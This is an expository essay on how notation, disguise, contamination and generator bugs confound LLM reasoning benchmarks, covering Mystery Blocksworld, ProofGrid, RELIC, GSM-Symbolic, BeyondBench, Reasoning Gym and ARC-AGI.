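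A small task language can still be familiar. OpenXOR's two operations take a couple of sentences to explain. Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, has only four actions, but researchers can make it much harder for language models just by changing the names.

### Blocksworld under other names

In Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Every action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that make some facts true and others false. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) used Blocksworld in *PlanBench* to test planning because they thought common-sense tasks could not separate planning from remembered knowledge.

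PlanBench also contains disguised copies of the same problems. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) traces the idea to Mystery, a planning puzzle by the AI researcher Drew McDermott. Mystery Blocksworld gives the actions and facts misleading names, and another version uses random strings instead. The table shows the action of picking up a block in the original and both disguised forms, with the random strings shortened.

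| | Ordinary version | Mystery Blocksworld | Random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Pick up the block | Attack the object | u64y object_0 |
| Must be true first | The block is clear, the block is on the table, the hand is empty | Province object, Planet object, Harmony | tv30 object_0, af9t object_0, cq14 |
| Becomes true | The hand is holding the block | Pain object | a46z object_0 |
| Becomes false | All three conditions above | All three conditions above | All three conditions above |

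If a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is to swap them, the solver unstacks the blue block, puts it down, picks up the orange block and stacks it on the blue one. Mystery Blocksworld renames these four actions feast, succumb, attack and overcome. A classical planner, a program that searches for plans from a formal description, does equally well on all three versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

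Language models used to do much worse on disguised Blocksworld than on the undisguised version. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B scored highest on the undisguised version, at 62.6%, but solved only 0.8% of the disguised problems with the same kind of prompt. Claude 3 Opus fell from 59.3% to zero. No ordinary language model reached 5% on the disguised version, and GPT-4 got only 10% when the prompt included a full translation back into blocks.

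OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to make real progress. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of those with random strings. Its average time per problem rose from 40 seconds to 83 and then 111. It wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable random-string problems impossible, a mistake it never made on the ordinary problems.

### Frontier models against classical planners

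The problems in that test were small. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder ones from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld, elevator control and the box-pushing game Sokoban. They generated 45 new tasks per domain. Some Blocksworld tasks had hundreds of blocks, and the longest plans had more than 1,000 steps. Models had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a program checked every plan.

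The planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task. Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, was the strongest. In the disguised tasks, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
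| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner when the names were meaningful and nearly as many when they weren't. The planners still used far less compute, since they ran on a single processor core and typically needed only seconds. But the older conclusion that language models can't plan no longer holds.

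Disguise doesn't fully prevent recognition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often identified Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains from the structure of the rules alone, though it never identified the remaining four. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped much, because disguise reduced the number of tasks the model solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others.

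Small gaps may also be partly chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more disguised Transport tasks than ordinary ones, and Gemini 3 Pro did the same on Blocksworld. With one attempt per task, a difference of a few tasks in either direction means little.

### What the gap can mean

Two logically identical versions of a problem require the same search, so a real gap between a model's scores on them must come from something other than search difficulty, and researchers disagree about what.

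Valmeekam and colleagues took the near-zero scores of ordinary models as a sign that these models retrieve plans approximately from their training data. Some evidence supports this. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a language model trained to plan in ordinary Blocksworld scored 0% on the disguised version and tended to write the original action names, even when given the first step as a hint. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (2025) also reports that performance dropped drastically on disguised versions of well-known logic puzzles, which models may have memorised.

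But familiar names can help a model without giving it a plan. A reader who knows what blocks are doesn't need to be told that a block leaves the table when someone picks it up, and PlanBench's ordinary prompt doesn't include that rule. The Mystery prompt has to list every such change. People would probably also find it harder to keep track of Province, Harmony and Pain than of blocks on a table, but that wouldn't mean they can't plan.

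The disguise can also add other difficulties. Gemini 1.5 Pro returned no answers to the Mystery problems because its safety filter classed the prompt, which mentions attacks and pain, as possibly dangerous. Random strings are long and easy to miscopy. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so a lower limit would probably have widened its gap.

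Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, replacing a larger share of the names with meaningless ones each time. The model solved 67.5% of the problems with the original names, 47.5% with half of the names replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced.

Debnath and colleagues attribute the whole drop to how well the model could interpret the names. The model always attempted a plan, and its extra failures came from badly formed actions or actions whose conditions did not hold. A badly formed action may only be a copying error, while an action whose conditions do not hold suggests that the model lost track of the blocks. The size of the drop is also a rough estimate, since it is only 11 problems out of 40.

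Under the product model, the two scores can't separate the effect of notation from the effect of planning. If o1-preview planned equally well in both versions and always understood the ordinary one, it understood the Mystery notation about 54% of the time (52.8 divided by 97.8). If the familiar names also helped it recall plans, part of the drop comes from planning, and the 54% estimate is too low.

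A high score on the disguised version is easier to interpret than a low one. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks, which shows that its planning doesn't depend much on meaningful names. A low score could come from weak planning, poor learning of the notation or copying errors, so showing a failure to reason would take a further test.

### Proofs in a language that fits in the prompt

Disguised Blocksworld uses renaming to make a familiar puzzle unfamiliar. ProofGrid, a benchmark of logical proofs, uses an unfamiliar language that is meant to be as easy as possible to learn. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2025) introduced a first version. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, May 2026) presents a larger version with 15 tasks.

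Many of the proofs are in NDL, a small language for natural deduction, the style of logic closest to ordinary step-by-step argument. This short proof shows that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C:

```
assert premise-1 := (A ==> B)
assert premise-2 := (B ==> C)
assume A {
  B BY mp on premise-1, A;
  C BY mp on premise-2, B
}
```

The rule "mp" (modus ponens) takes an implication and its first half and gives its second half. A checker keeps a list of everything the proof may use at each point. The list starts with the two premises, gains A inside the braces, and then gains B. When the braces close, the checker removes A and records that A implies C. Without the line "assume A", the next step would fail because A would not be on the list.

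The tasks fall into four main kinds:

- In proof writing, the model receives premises and a conclusion and has to connect them.
- In proof checking, it judges whether a proof is correct and has to locate the first error if there is one.
- In proof masking, it restores formulas or rule names that the researchers have hidden.
- In gap-filling, it supplies whole missing steps.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou avoided several confounds from earlier puzzles. Their problems and answers are at most a few pages long, so a model should not fail because it runs out of room, as it might in Tower of Hanoi. They also left out puzzles that a standard program can solve, including Sudoku and satisfiability. When a model writes a proof, a program checks each step, so the model can't earn credit by guessing that the conclusion follows.

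### Strict and lenient marking

Even with a tiny task language, syntax errors substantially confounded the measurement of reasoning. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a correct proof in English, but when it wrote the proof in NDL, it grouped the first two parts of "p and q and r" together. NDL groups the last two, as explained in the prompt, so the checker rejected the proof.

The researchers therefore scored the first proof-writing task twice. A strict checker applied every rule of NDL. A lenient one repaired missing semicolons and brackets, ignored double negations and accepted "B and A" where the proof required "A and B". It still rejected steps that did not follow logically. The table shows some of the results on the 400 problems and the strict score as a fraction of the lenient one.

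| Model | Strict score | Lenient score | Strict as a fraction of lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 92% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 21% | 60% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 0.67 |

Lenient marking added 19 points on average across 24 models. The smallest gain was 5 points and the largest 39, for R1, which rose from about nineteenth place to twelfth. If the lenient score measures finding a proof, the last column estimates how reliably each model could write that proof in NDL. A designer can divide out this kind of side measurement.

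The estimate is imperfect because it is hard to tell a slip from a misunderstanding. The lenient checker accepts a proof that uses the rule for the left half of an "and" where it needs the rule for the right half. Some models that make this mistake probably just picked the wrong name, but others may not understand the rule.

The problems in this task were also fairly easy once a model knew the notation. Three quarters of them involve at most three basic statements, and so at most eight combinations of true and false. Models did much worse on the harder tasks. On one, o3 solved 22% and o4-mini 6%, and no model in the May 2026 tests solved the hardest ones.

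Models also often wrote a faulty step in a proof but rejected the same step when the researchers showed it to them separately. In those cases they seem to have learned the rule but applied it inconsistently, a reasoning weakness that a test of single steps would miss.

### Should the language be unfamiliar?

One objection to ProofGrid is that models have hardly seen NDL in training, so their errors may come from unfamiliarity with the language. A familiar proof language such as Lean would avoid this. Arkoudas and Batzoglou reply that Lean would reward models for memorised patterns, and that a test of reasoning should check whether a model can understand and follow a set of rules. They add that fairness requires only the same clear criteria for every model.

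I find the first part of the reply reasonable, but it makes learning a notation from the prompt part of what the benchmark measures. The lenient checker works against this by removing many of the errors that come from learning the notation badly. Treating all models the same way also doesn't remove a confound that affects them unequally, as the gains of 5 to 39 points show. Publishing both scores answers the objection better, because readers can choose the one that matches their question.

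Familiar wording isn't always easier either. *Query4Regex* (Hahn and Han, 2026) compares plain English with a formal language on tasks involving regular expressions, which are short patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, the pattern a|b matches "a" or "b". A task might be to join two patterns and then let the result repeat any number of times. The formal version names every intermediate result, whereas the English version may refer to one only as "it".

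Hahn and Han used 1,000 tasks with one to three operations each and checked mathematically whether the model's pattern matched exactly the right strings. They report that the formal language raised accuracy by up to 6.74 percentage points on average. That figure fits the scores calculated only on answers that were valid patterns. Across all answers, the average gain was about 4 points.

The average also combines different results for two kinds of model. The three reasoning models gained about 7 points without examples in the prompt and 11 points with five examples. The three ordinary models lost a little in both settings. For example, Phi-4 fell from 21.2% to 18.0% with examples. A formal language seems to help models that can work through its steps, while the others do about as well with English.

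Even in the best setting, more than half of all answers weren't valid patterns. The formal instructions made the question less ambiguous but did not address the invalid format of the answers.

Results from planning research are also mixed. Valmeekam and colleagues found that ordinary models did better with plain English than with PDDL, the standard formal language for planning problems. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did about equally well with both once the prompt included a few examples. In the 3-SAT tests, R1's reasoning was more orderly on bare formulas than on stories about ordering food.

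### When the language itself grows

NDL stays the same size however hard the problem is, but *RELIC*, by Petty, Hu and colleagues, makes problems harder partly by making the language larger. Each prompt contains a complete grammar, made of replacement rules, and a string of symbols. The model has to decide whether the grammar can produce the string.

A grammar might have three rules: S becomes A B, A becomes "x", and B becomes "y". Starting from S, it can produce only "x y", so a model asked whether it can produce "y x" should answer no. Petty and colleagues generated 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules like the first, which replace one symbol with two, and strings of up to 50 symbols. New grammars are easy to generate, so contamination is very unlikely.

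OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% accuracy, where guessing would get 50%. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%. Accuracy fell as the grammars and strings grew, and every model was at or below chance on grammars with nearly 500 rules. These models are from spring 2025, so current ones may do better.

Notation explains only part of this effect. The number of steps that standard methods need for the task grows in proportion to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so doubling the string takes about eight times as much work. A larger grammar has more rules to read, more lookups to make and more combinations to try, and RELIC does not separate their effects.

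Petty and colleagues checked whether the models misunderstood the task. Models often solved small cases by a valid method, so they had at least learned the format. Training two small Gemma models on examples with answers did not improve their scores, although small models might fail to learn such a task for other reasons.

The stronger evidence is how the models' effort changed as the strings got longer. For the OpenAI models, the amount of reasoning peaked on fairly short strings, at about a tenth of the token limit, and then fell. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, switched at about the same point from working through the rules to guessing from features such as the string's length. A model that does this has understood the question but stopped working through it, which is a different weakness from being unable to use the rules.

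### Testing the same problems in several notations

A benchmark designer can check how much notation affects scores by giving models the same problems in several notations. For Blocksworld, these could be ordinary names, random names and a formal planning language. The report should include each model's score in every notation and the difference between its highest and lowest scores.

A single disguise isn't enough. O1-preview scored 15.5 points lower with random strings than with misleading words, although the two prompts also differed in format. A designer should generate several sets of random names and keep the rest of the prompt identical. Each model should also take the test twice in the same notation, because some variation is chance. The token limit should be high enough that extra reading doesn't leave less room for reasoning.

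The designer should also report which problems each model solved. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems with ordinary names and 60 with random ones. The 60 may all be among the 70, in which case the random names only made it fail ten problems it had otherwise solved. With the same totals, the overlap could be as small as 30, and the model's success on a given problem would then depend heavily on the wording.

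## Generated arithmetic and logic problems: what fresh instances prevent and what they do not

A disguised puzzle loses much of its value once researchers publish it, because models may then be trained on it. A generator can make new puzzles for every test, so models are unlikely to have been trained on the exact questions, but they may still have been trained on thousands of others from the same generator.

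### A generator for the tutor puzzle

A short program could generate puzzles like the one about four tutors who each teach on one of four days. It would work in six steps:

1. The template fixes the wording and leaves gaps. One tutor is never free on a certain day, a second has to teach on the day right after a third, and two tutors must not have neighbouring days.
2. The program fills the gaps at random. There are 16 ways to fill the first clue, 12 for the second and 6 for the third, so 1,152 versions in all.
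3. A solver tries all 24 possible timetables and notes which ones satisfy every clue.
4. A uniqueness check keeps a version only if exactly one timetable fits. Of the 1,152 versions, 216 have no solution, 888 have several and 48 have exactly one.
5. A filter rejects trivial cases, such as puzzles that still have a single solution after the program deletes a clue. All 48 pass.
6. A marking program reads the model's answer and compares it with the stored timetable.

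These steps guarantee a correct answer key but not a good test. In all 48 puzzles, the two tutors with consecutive days teach on Tuesday and Wednesday, and the tutor who is barred from either Monday or Thursday teaches on the other. Apart from the names, there are only two different puzzles, so a model that has learned the pattern can solve them without searching.

### The chance of having seen a question

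If a generator can produce *P* different instances, all equally likely, and a model saw *T* of them in training, the chance that a fresh instance is one the model saw is at most *T*/*P*. For example, if the model saw a billion of 10¹⁵ possible instances, that chance is at most one in a million, and a test of 1,000 questions has at most a one in a thousand chance of including a question the model saw.

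The tutor generator has a *P* of 48. If someone published 200 of its puzzles, chosen at random, the set would leave out fewer than one of the 48 on average.

*P* has to count different questions, which is easy to get wrong. *BeyondBench*, a collection of 44 generated tasks, claims more than 10¹⁵ instances per task by multiplying the number of parameter settings by the number of random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices), but two seeds can produce the same question. Its Tower of Hanoi task varies the number of disks from 3 to 12, the letters that label the pegs and the starting position, and the paper claims more than 10¹⁸ instances. There are 15,600 ways to label the pegs with three different letters and about 797,000 starting positions, which makes about 12 billion puzzles. Allowing any target position as well would raise the total to about 5 × 10¹⁵, and most of these would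 differ only in their labels.

The argument also requires a fresh random draw. BeyondBench used the seed 42 in all its experiments for reproducibility, so anyone with the public code can generate the same questions. If those questions end up in training data, the size of *P* no longer offers any protection.

### New versions of school mathematics problems

To measure how much contamination inflates scores, researchers need new questions that are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write a counterpart to GSM8K, the public set of grade-school word problems. From 2,108 drafts, they removed those with errors or disputed answers, then removed more so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The remaining 1,205 problems make up GSM1k.

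Several checks tested how closely the new problems matched those in GSM8K. People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Under time pressure, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which are too old to have been trained on GSM8K, did about equally well on both sets.

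Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the Phi and Mistral families dropped consistently. The strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to drop more, which suggests partial memorisation. But contaminated models could still reason, as Phi-2 dropped by 6% and still solved more than half of the new problems.

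In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) generated questions from templates instead of having people write them. They replaced the names and numbers in 100 GSM8K questions with blanks, then produced 50 versions of each. They reviewed 10 samples per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

GSM-Symbolic tested 25 models on 5,000 questions made by changing the names and numbers in GSM8K problems. The questions were divided into 50 sets of 100, and scores varied between sets, by about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Most models also did worse on the new versions than on the originals. The researchers took this as a sign that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

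ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* argues that the variation is unsurprising, because a model can understand a problem and still make an arithmetic mistake. A rough calculation supports this. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1% on the new versions. If it has that chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores should then differ by about 17 points, slightly more than the spread Mirzadeh and colleagues found.

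Larger numbers may account for some of the drop, since the new questions often contain them. In the template printed in the GSM-Symbolic paper, the total number of toys is between 100 and 500, while the original question has 62. An ICLR Blogposts article estimates that larger numbers alone would lower accuracy on this template by 4.5 points for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.8 points for Llama 3 8B. Phi-3.5-mini's actual drop across all templates was 5.9 points, but this template may not be typical.

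Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in question difficulty. They confirmed that the new versions contain larger numbers, and found a statistically significant change in only 8 models. After they adjusted for number size, the change was no longer significant in 4 of the 8. When the models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, larger numbers had no significant effect.

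These results weaken the original claim but don't refute it. With only 100 original questions, a real drop of a few points is hard to detect. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that for 21 of the 25 models, the score on the originals was on the high side of the scores on the new versions. Such a lopsided split is unlikely to be chance, but it isn't specific evidence of contamination, because slightly harder new questions would also lower every model's score.

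### Irrelevant details

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported much larger drops when they added a sentence that should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.0% on such questions.

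Apple did not release these questions, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 similar ones. On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a drop close to the original one. But many of the added details were ambiguous. In one question, the added detail was that some baskets in a basketball game had counted as two points instead of three, which could well change the total.

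GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 added details to be clearly irrelevant. On those, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero. The same was true when a second model did the filtering and kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. The filter may have favoured details that are easy to ignore, but the result suggests that most of the large drop came from models trying to use information that a questioner would normally include for a reason.

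### Altering puzzles to separate memory from reasoning

A more direct test for memorisation is to change a puzzle slightly so that the old answer becomes wrong. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) does this with Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. It either replaces a whole statement or changes one element of a statement.

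For example, Oliver says, "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave." Jacob says, "We are the same kind." Of the four possible combinations, only one is consistent: Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Changing "knave" to "knight" in Oliver's statement makes both of them knights. The altered puzzle takes the same amount of work, so a model that solves the original by reasoning should solve the altered one about as often. A model that remembers the original answer will tend to repeat it.

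For the *Unpuzzles* set in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and changed as little text as possible to make the answers obvious. One original asks whether 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons can all become the same colour if, whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. They can't, but the proof takes some thought. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so all the chameleons can become maroon if each purple one meets a yellow one.

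Models did worse on the easy versions than on the originals. OpenAI's o1 solved 86.7% of the originals but 59.8% of the easy versions. Of its 97 answers to the easy versions, 22 were wrong because they nearly repeated the solution to the original puzzle. Malek and colleagues also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a different story but the same logic.

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version with a new story |
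|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

Every model did better with the new story, which is good evidence that memory of the familiar wording misled them, but it doesn't show that the models can't reason. O3, the strongest model on the easy versions, scored slightly higher on them than on the originals in this subset. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be even less affected.

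Making such changes by hand is slow. Xu, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *RE-IMAGINE*, automated the process by using a version of each GSM8K question written as a short Python program. They changed the program, ran it to get the new answer, and translated the change back into English where necessary. The method makes three levels of question:

- "Observe" questions are the originals.
- "Mutate" questions have new numbers or an irrelevant detail.
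- "Imagine" questions add a statement that revises the problem, such as an assumption that one of the quantities had a different value.

Most models scored about 95% on the original questions and lost around 10% when only the numbers changed. The larger models coped well with irrelevant details. All the models did worse on the "imagine" questions. "Imagine" questions that needed only three calculation steps were harder than original questions that needed seven, so the number of steps was not the main cause.

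The drop in scores from new numbers has the same possible explanations as the one in GSM-Symbolic. Xu and colleagues kept each number's type and sign, but the arithmetic may still have become harder. The "imagine" questions also require the model to work out which earlier statement the new one replaces. Adding some altered questions to the worked examples in the prompt improved most models' scores considerably, so the unfamiliar type of question probably caused part of the difficulty.

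### BeyondBench and the case for standard algorithms

BeyondBench generates its questions from scratch. Its 44 tasks range from adding and sorting lists to Sudoku, and a solver finds every valid answer to each puzzle so that the marking program can accept any of them. The researchers tested 101 models on 1,000 questions per task variation, or 100 for commercial models.

GPT-5, which had access to tools in some of the tests, scored 97.3% on the easy tasks, 81.7% on the medium ones and 71.7% on the hard ones. GPT-OSS-120B, the best open model, scored 93.3%, 75.3% and 59.4%. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy was 16.81% lower. These are 2025 models, so their scores are weak evidence of the current state of the art.

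BeyondBench claims that models scoring over 90% on static benchmarks such as GSM8K reach only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. But it compares school word problems with its own hard tasks, which include Sudoku and satisfiability, so the difference in difficulty could explain the entire gap. GSM1k is much better evidence about contamination because its questions closely match those in GSM8K.

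Critics could object that textbooks explain how to solve most of these tasks. BeyondBench replies that learning a general method from similar problems is real learning, which a test should reward, and that it aims only to prevent models from memorising particular questions. It also argues that carrying out a known procedure correctly is a prerequisite for reasoning. Both replies are reasonable for a test of execution, but as with Tower of Hanoi, a high score doesn't show that a model could devise the method itself.

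BeyondBench also tries to keep answer length from affecting scores by leaving out puzzles whose solutions exceed a model's output limit. For Tower of Hanoi, it stops at 8 disks for models limited to 32,000 tokens and suggests 10 for those limited to 128,000. This introduces another confound, because models with different limits may face puzzles of different sizes. It would be fairer to give every model the same sizes and report unfinished answers separately.

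### Training on the test's generator

Generators are also useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for correct answers, so developers need many problems that a program can mark. Reasoning Gym is a library of more than 100 generators for this purpose. Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2025) introduced a second library, *Reasoning Core*, as a training environment and also used it to test GPT-5.

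A model can therefore train on the test's distribution of questions without seeing any of the test questions themselves. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) trained small Qwen models on Knights and Knaves puzzles with three to seven people, then tested them on the same kind of puzzle. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but the scores are weak evidence of general logical ability because the models had practised this kind of puzzle.

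Fresh puzzles make it unlikely that a model has seen the exact test puzzle, but they don't prevent it from having trained on the same kind. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, released about 10 billion tokens of puzzles from the 50 generators in a later version of the library. At an assumed 200 tokens per puzzle, that is 50 million puzzles, or an average of a million per generator. If a generator can make 10¹⁵ puzzles, the chance that a fresh one is in the set is at most one in a billion. A model trained on the set would still have practised that kind of puzzle about a million times.

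Even a very small model can learn some of these tasks quickly. Sileo and colleagues trained a model with 360 million parameters separately on each of 95 Reasoning Gym tasks, with ordinary text mixed in. After 300 training updates, it earned at least 90% of the available reward on six tasks, including graph colouring and propositional logic, and 5% or less on 45. They suggest that near-perfect scores may reflect mastery of a narrow set of outputs rather than a more general skill.

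Testers can make this kind of contamination less likely to affect scores in three ways:

- They can hold out whole task families, so that a model trained on timetables and Sudoku has to solve, say, a routing problem. The families must differ in their logic. A seating plan that follows the same rules as the tutor puzzle would be the same task with new words.
- They can change the rules. The planning generator in Reasoning Core invents new actions, conditions and effects for each problem instead of reusing Blocksworld. Developers can train on this generator too, but the model would then be practising how to learn new rules, which is closer to a general skill.
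- They can use sizes beyond the training range. The small network for Snowflake Sudoku, for example, did much worse on puzzles well above the sizes it had trained on.

Larger problems also need longer answers, so a drop in accuracy may come from accumulated slips. Malek and colleagues asked models which of four sets of values makes a logical formula true. When they tripled the maximum depth of the formulas, o1's accuracy fell from about 99% to about 39%, where guessing would give 25%. They describe the larger formulas as more tedious, not harder in principle. Testers should therefore combine larger problems with at least one of the other two methods.

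These methods require knowing what a model trained on, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose in full. It is safest to assume that they have used every public generator in training. A tester can write a new generator and keep it private, much as ARC-AGI relies on secret, hand-made puzzles.

### Errors that generators add

A bug in a generator can make every question it produces wrong, while a mistake in a handwritten question affects only that question. Sileo and colleagues used language models to look for bugs in two libraries, Reasoning Gym and SynLogic, then confirmed the findings by hand. They found serious defects in 13 of Reasoning Gym's 105 tasks and in nine SynLogic generators. They caution that these counts don't rank the libraries against their own, which they had already corrected with the same procedure.

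In one Reasoning Gym task, the model must predict whether a pattern in the Game of Life, a grid simulation, will halt. The scoring code converts both the model's answer and the correct answer from text to a true/false value. In Python, any non-empty text counts as true, even the word "False", so every non-empty answer gets full marks.

SynLogic's Futoshiki generator produces faulty questions. Futoshiki is a number puzzle with "greater than" and "less than" signs between some cells. The generator fills the grid first and then chooses each sign at random, regardless of the numbers. Each sign is wrong half the time, so with four signs only one stored solution in 16 satisfies its puzzle. A model that solves the puzzle correctly will usually be marked wrong.

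Other errors come from the wording. A Reasoning Gym task writes the square of minus two as -2^2, which conventionally means minus four. GSM-Symbolic's printed template sets the number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, where the original problem has 14. The larger numbers are unnatural and harder to add.

Errors in generated questions can look like weaknesses in the models. When Xu and colleagues checked their questions by hand, they found that 3.33% of those with new numbers and 6.67% of one type of "imagine" question were invalid. They say they reviewed 50 questions of each type, but these percentages fit 60 better. Invalid questions could explain up to a third of the 10% drop in scores on questions with new numbers. To allow for this, Xu and colleagues also report what each model would score if it got every invalid question right.

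In BeyondBench's medium tasks, most models, from one with 0.5 billion parameters to GPT-5, gave exactly 92.00% of their answers in a requested format, and none gave more. Models that differ so much in ability are unlikely to fail at the same rate, so the failures probably come from the questions or the marking program.

Random generation can also give a poor mix of difficulty, and larger instances are not always harder. In BeyondBench's cryptarithmetic puzzles, where each letter stands for a digit, GPT-OSS's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 90.4% as the words got longer, perhaps because longer words give more clues. Designers can group instances by how much work a solver does on them and draw equal numbers from each group. But solver effort doesn't always predict how difficult an instance is for models, so designers should also check the groups against models' scores.

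Sileo and colleagues recommend testing the marking program with answers known to be right, known to be wrong, badly formatted or nonsensical. A single nonsensical answer would have revealed the Game of Life bug.

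## ARC-AGI: new tasks that need little prior knowledge

A model can practise on a public generator until its puzzles are familiar. To prevent this, every task in the three ARC-AGI benchmarks has its own rule. People write the tasks by hand, the organisers test them on other people, and the tasks used for official scores stay secret.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, released the first version of ARC-AGI in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The benchmark is meant to measure intelligence, which the paper defines as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how efficiently a system learns new skills given the knowledge and experience it starts with. By this definition, a program that plays superhuman Go after millions of practice games is very skilled but not necessarily very intelligent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the benchmarks. It defines artificial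 general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

A test of learning has to require little prior knowledge, or knowledge becomes a confound. ARC-AGI tasks are meant to require only core knowledge, psychologists' term for the basic concepts people have from early childhood. Chollet's original list included objects, goals, counting and basic geometry. The foundation's paper on the newest version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists objects, geometry, simple physics such as gravity, and the idea that some things act on purpose. It also bans digits, letters, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green meaning "go".

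### A small grid task

A task in ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and one or more test grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to the test grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, which language models usually receive as digits. In this made-up task, 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

```
Example 1 input    Example 1 output
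1 1 0 0 0          2 2 0 0 0
1 0 0 0 0          2 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 1 1          0 0 0 1 1

Example 2 input    Example 2 output
1 0 0 0 0          1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1          0 2 2 2 2

Test input         Answer
0 1 0 0 0          0 1 0 0 0
0 1 0 1 1          0 1 0 2 2
0 0 0 1 1          0 0 0 2 2
```

In the first example, the shape that turns red is the leftmost, the highest and the largest, and the only one with a corner. In the second example, the single cell at the top left stays blue, which rules out "leftmost" and "highest". The shape that turns red is a straight line, which rules out "has a corner". "Turn the largest shape red" fits both examples, so the square in the test grid should turn red.

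The task requires only the ideas of an object and a count. The hard part is working out the right rule from two examples, and a solver can't look the rule up because no other task uses quite the same one.

Presenting the grids as digits may add a confound. A person who sees the colours spots the square at once. In text read row by row, a cell and the one below it are five digits apart, or 30 apart in a grid 30 cells wide, so a model has to reconstruct the shapes before it can work out the rule.

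### Written by hand and tested on people

Because people write a new rule by hand for every task, ARC-AGI has far fewer tasks than a generator could produce. The foundation tested commercial models on ARC-AGI-1 with a set of only 100 tasks.

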